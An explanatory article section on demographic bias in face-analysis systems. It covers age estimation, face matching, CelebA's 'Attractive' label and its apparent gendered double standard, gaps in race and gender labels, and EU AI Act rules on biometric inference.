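These systems have since improved, with average errors and demographic disparities both falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms submitted to NIST, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But the choice of algorithm still matters. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, that the rankings change with the demographic group and age threshold.

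A model with a small average error can also make many wrong decisions. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes a model whose estimates were off by 2.94 years on average. At an eligibility age of 60, its false rejection rate was 21.4% under an exact cut-off and 11.0% when the rule allowed a margin. Its average error differed by 0.3 years between women and men, but according to the paper, this gap does not measure harm. The people affected are those the system wrongly rejects or sends for a manual check, so an audit should compare how often this happens in each group.

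Audits rarely count some of the groups at risk. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns of possible bias against people with facial deformities, as well as bias by gender and skin colour.

Audits of face matching, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, also still find differences between demographic groups. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial cloud services in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*. The two most accurate, from Amazon and Verigram, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women in a set of celebrity photographs. The pattern differed in photographs of athletes, so the researchers suspect that much of the apparent bias came from the test data. Their celebrity set had only ten names per demographic group.

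Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that differences between groups persist in NIST's much larger tests of face matching. However, face matching does not predict a trait that could be associated with gender in the training data. These differences are evidence that face systems can serve groups unequally, but not that the CelebA mechanism is responsible.

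### When the label is a judgment

Balancing the data treats the labels as correct. That is reasonable for hair colour, where a wrong label is a mistake about something visible. CelebA's "Attractive" label records the taste of the people who assigned it. A network that reproduced all of these labels would reach 100% worst-group accuracy and satisfy equalized odds, but it would also reproduce any double standard in the labels.

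Park and He looked for such a double standard in May 2026. They took the clusters of traits described earlier, seven bundles in all, and assigned each image to the bundle with the largest share of its traits present. They then fitted this model to the probability $p$ that an image has the "Attractive" label:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_{k=2}^{7}\beta_kC_k+\gamma M+\sum_{k=2}^{7}\delta_kC_kM.$$

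$C_k$ is 1 if the image belongs to bundle $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 for images labelled "Male". The first bundle, which includes "Young", makeup, jewellery and smiling, is the baseline. Each $\beta_k$ compares another bundle with that baseline among women, and $\delta_k$ is how much that comparison differs between men and women.

Women received the "Attractive" label more often than men in six of the seven bundles. The exception combines signs of ageing, such as grey hair and a receding hairline, with facial hair, neckties, glasses and a double chin:

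| Share labelled "Attractive" | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youthful, feminine-coded bundle | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Ageing, masculine-coded bundle | 5.9% | 9.9% |

The odds of being labelled attractive are about 47 times lower for women in the second bundle than for women in the first. For men, the odds are 3.6 times lower in the second bundle. The factor is therefore about 13 times as large for women (95% confidence interval 6 to 28).

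This estimate rests on very few images of women, despite the size of the dataset. The published coefficients and standard errors match a group of 119 images of women in the ageing bundle, 7 of them labelled "Attractive". Some of these images may show the same woman, which would make the interval too narrow.

The comparison is also uneven because "Male" is one of the 14 traits in the ageing bundle. Every man already has one trait, so a woman needs more of the others to reach the same share. The women in the bundle may therefore show more signs of ageing than the men. Park and He formed the bundles again without "Male" and found an effect in the same direction, but only 255 of the 21,030 images in the new ageing bundle showed women. They conclude that the results are consistent with a double standard, but do not claim that labellers would have judged a man and a woman of matching appearance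 differently.

They also fitted separate models for women and men to predict "Attractive" from the other labels, and found that the standards differed. "Chubby" generally lowered the prediction for women but not for men, while "Smiling" tended to raise it for women and lower it for men.

Accuracy by group did not reveal a problem with the labels. Park and He trained an image network that predicted the "Attractive" label with 92.0% accuracy for older men and 77% to 81% accuracy for the other three combinations of age and gender. Few older men have the label, so a network can score well on them by almost always predicting that it is absent.

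Balancing could make the "attractive" label equally common among women and men, but it would not change which women and men receive it. The women labelled attractive would still be mostly young and wearing makeup. Removing that standard of attractiveness would require new labels or not predicting attractiveness.

CelebA's labels also influence research on other systems. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) measured the attractiveness of computer-generated faces using a group of models trained on CelebA and two other datasets. These models rated 46% of faces as low in attractiveness when the prompt specified a disgusted person, compared with 3.4% when it specified no emotion. If CelebA's labels penalise older women, some of that penalty could carry over into such measurements, although combining several datasets should dilute it.

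None of this directly measures harm to a person. Park and He cite earlier experiments in which people found stereotyped image-search results unpleasant, but seeing them had no detectable immediate effect on people's beliefs or behaviour. Harm would be more direct if a dating service used attractiveness scores to decide whom to show, or an employer used them to decide whom to interview.

### People whom CelebA cannot show

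Nobody can repeat the Gender Shades audit with CelebA's labels, because they do not include race or skin type. The dataset has a "Pale Skin" label, but Park and He warn that it is not a validated measure of either. Even a network with equal accuracy on all four hair-and-gender groups could do much worse on Black women than on white women.

Researchers who want to study skin tone have to bring in other data. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested six image-editing models on CelebA and on CelebSET, a smaller celebrity dataset with labels for light and dark skin. The models sometimes made unrequested changes, such as altering hair colour when asked to change only the hairstyle. Almost all did this more often for dark-skinned men. CelebA alone could have shown a difference between men and women, but not by skin tone. Even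 the CelebSET sample had only 39 images of dark-skinned women, from 15 people.

A system can also fail a group by underrepresenting it. Wei and colleagues found that young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces from eight image generators, a quarter of the share that an unbiased generator would produce. Accuracy doesn't measure this kind of failure, because there is no photograph of a real person to misclassify.

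CelebA's gender label also has only two values. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. More photographs would not solve the second problem, because a system that can output only "male" or "female" has no correct answer for a non-binary person.

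Audits still lack the data to check for such failures. The 2026 study of national ID systems reported no results for transgender people because it had too few images of them, only 42 from 26 individuals. *CIFA* (2026) proposes searching for hidden subgroups defined by visual context as well as by demographic labels. This could reveal failures on groups nobody had thought to label, such as women with short blond hair.

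### Withdrawn products and the law

Several companies have stopped offering some face-attribute predictions. Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-recognition service in 2020, and IBM left the face-recognition market that year. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. Hair is also the subject of the standard CelebA task. Withdrawing a feature removes both its errors and any judgment built into its labels, whereas balancing can address only some of the errors.

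The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates these systems according to what they infer and where people use them. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

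The Act classes most other emotion recognition as high-risk, along with systems that infer sensitive or protected attributes from biometric data, which probably include gender classifiers. Rules that take effect later than the bans will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act's list of banned inferences does not include attractiveness.

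The Act's preamble says that the ban on biometric categorisation does not cover sorting lawfully acquired images by hair or eye colour, and gives law enforcement as an example of where such sorting might be useful.
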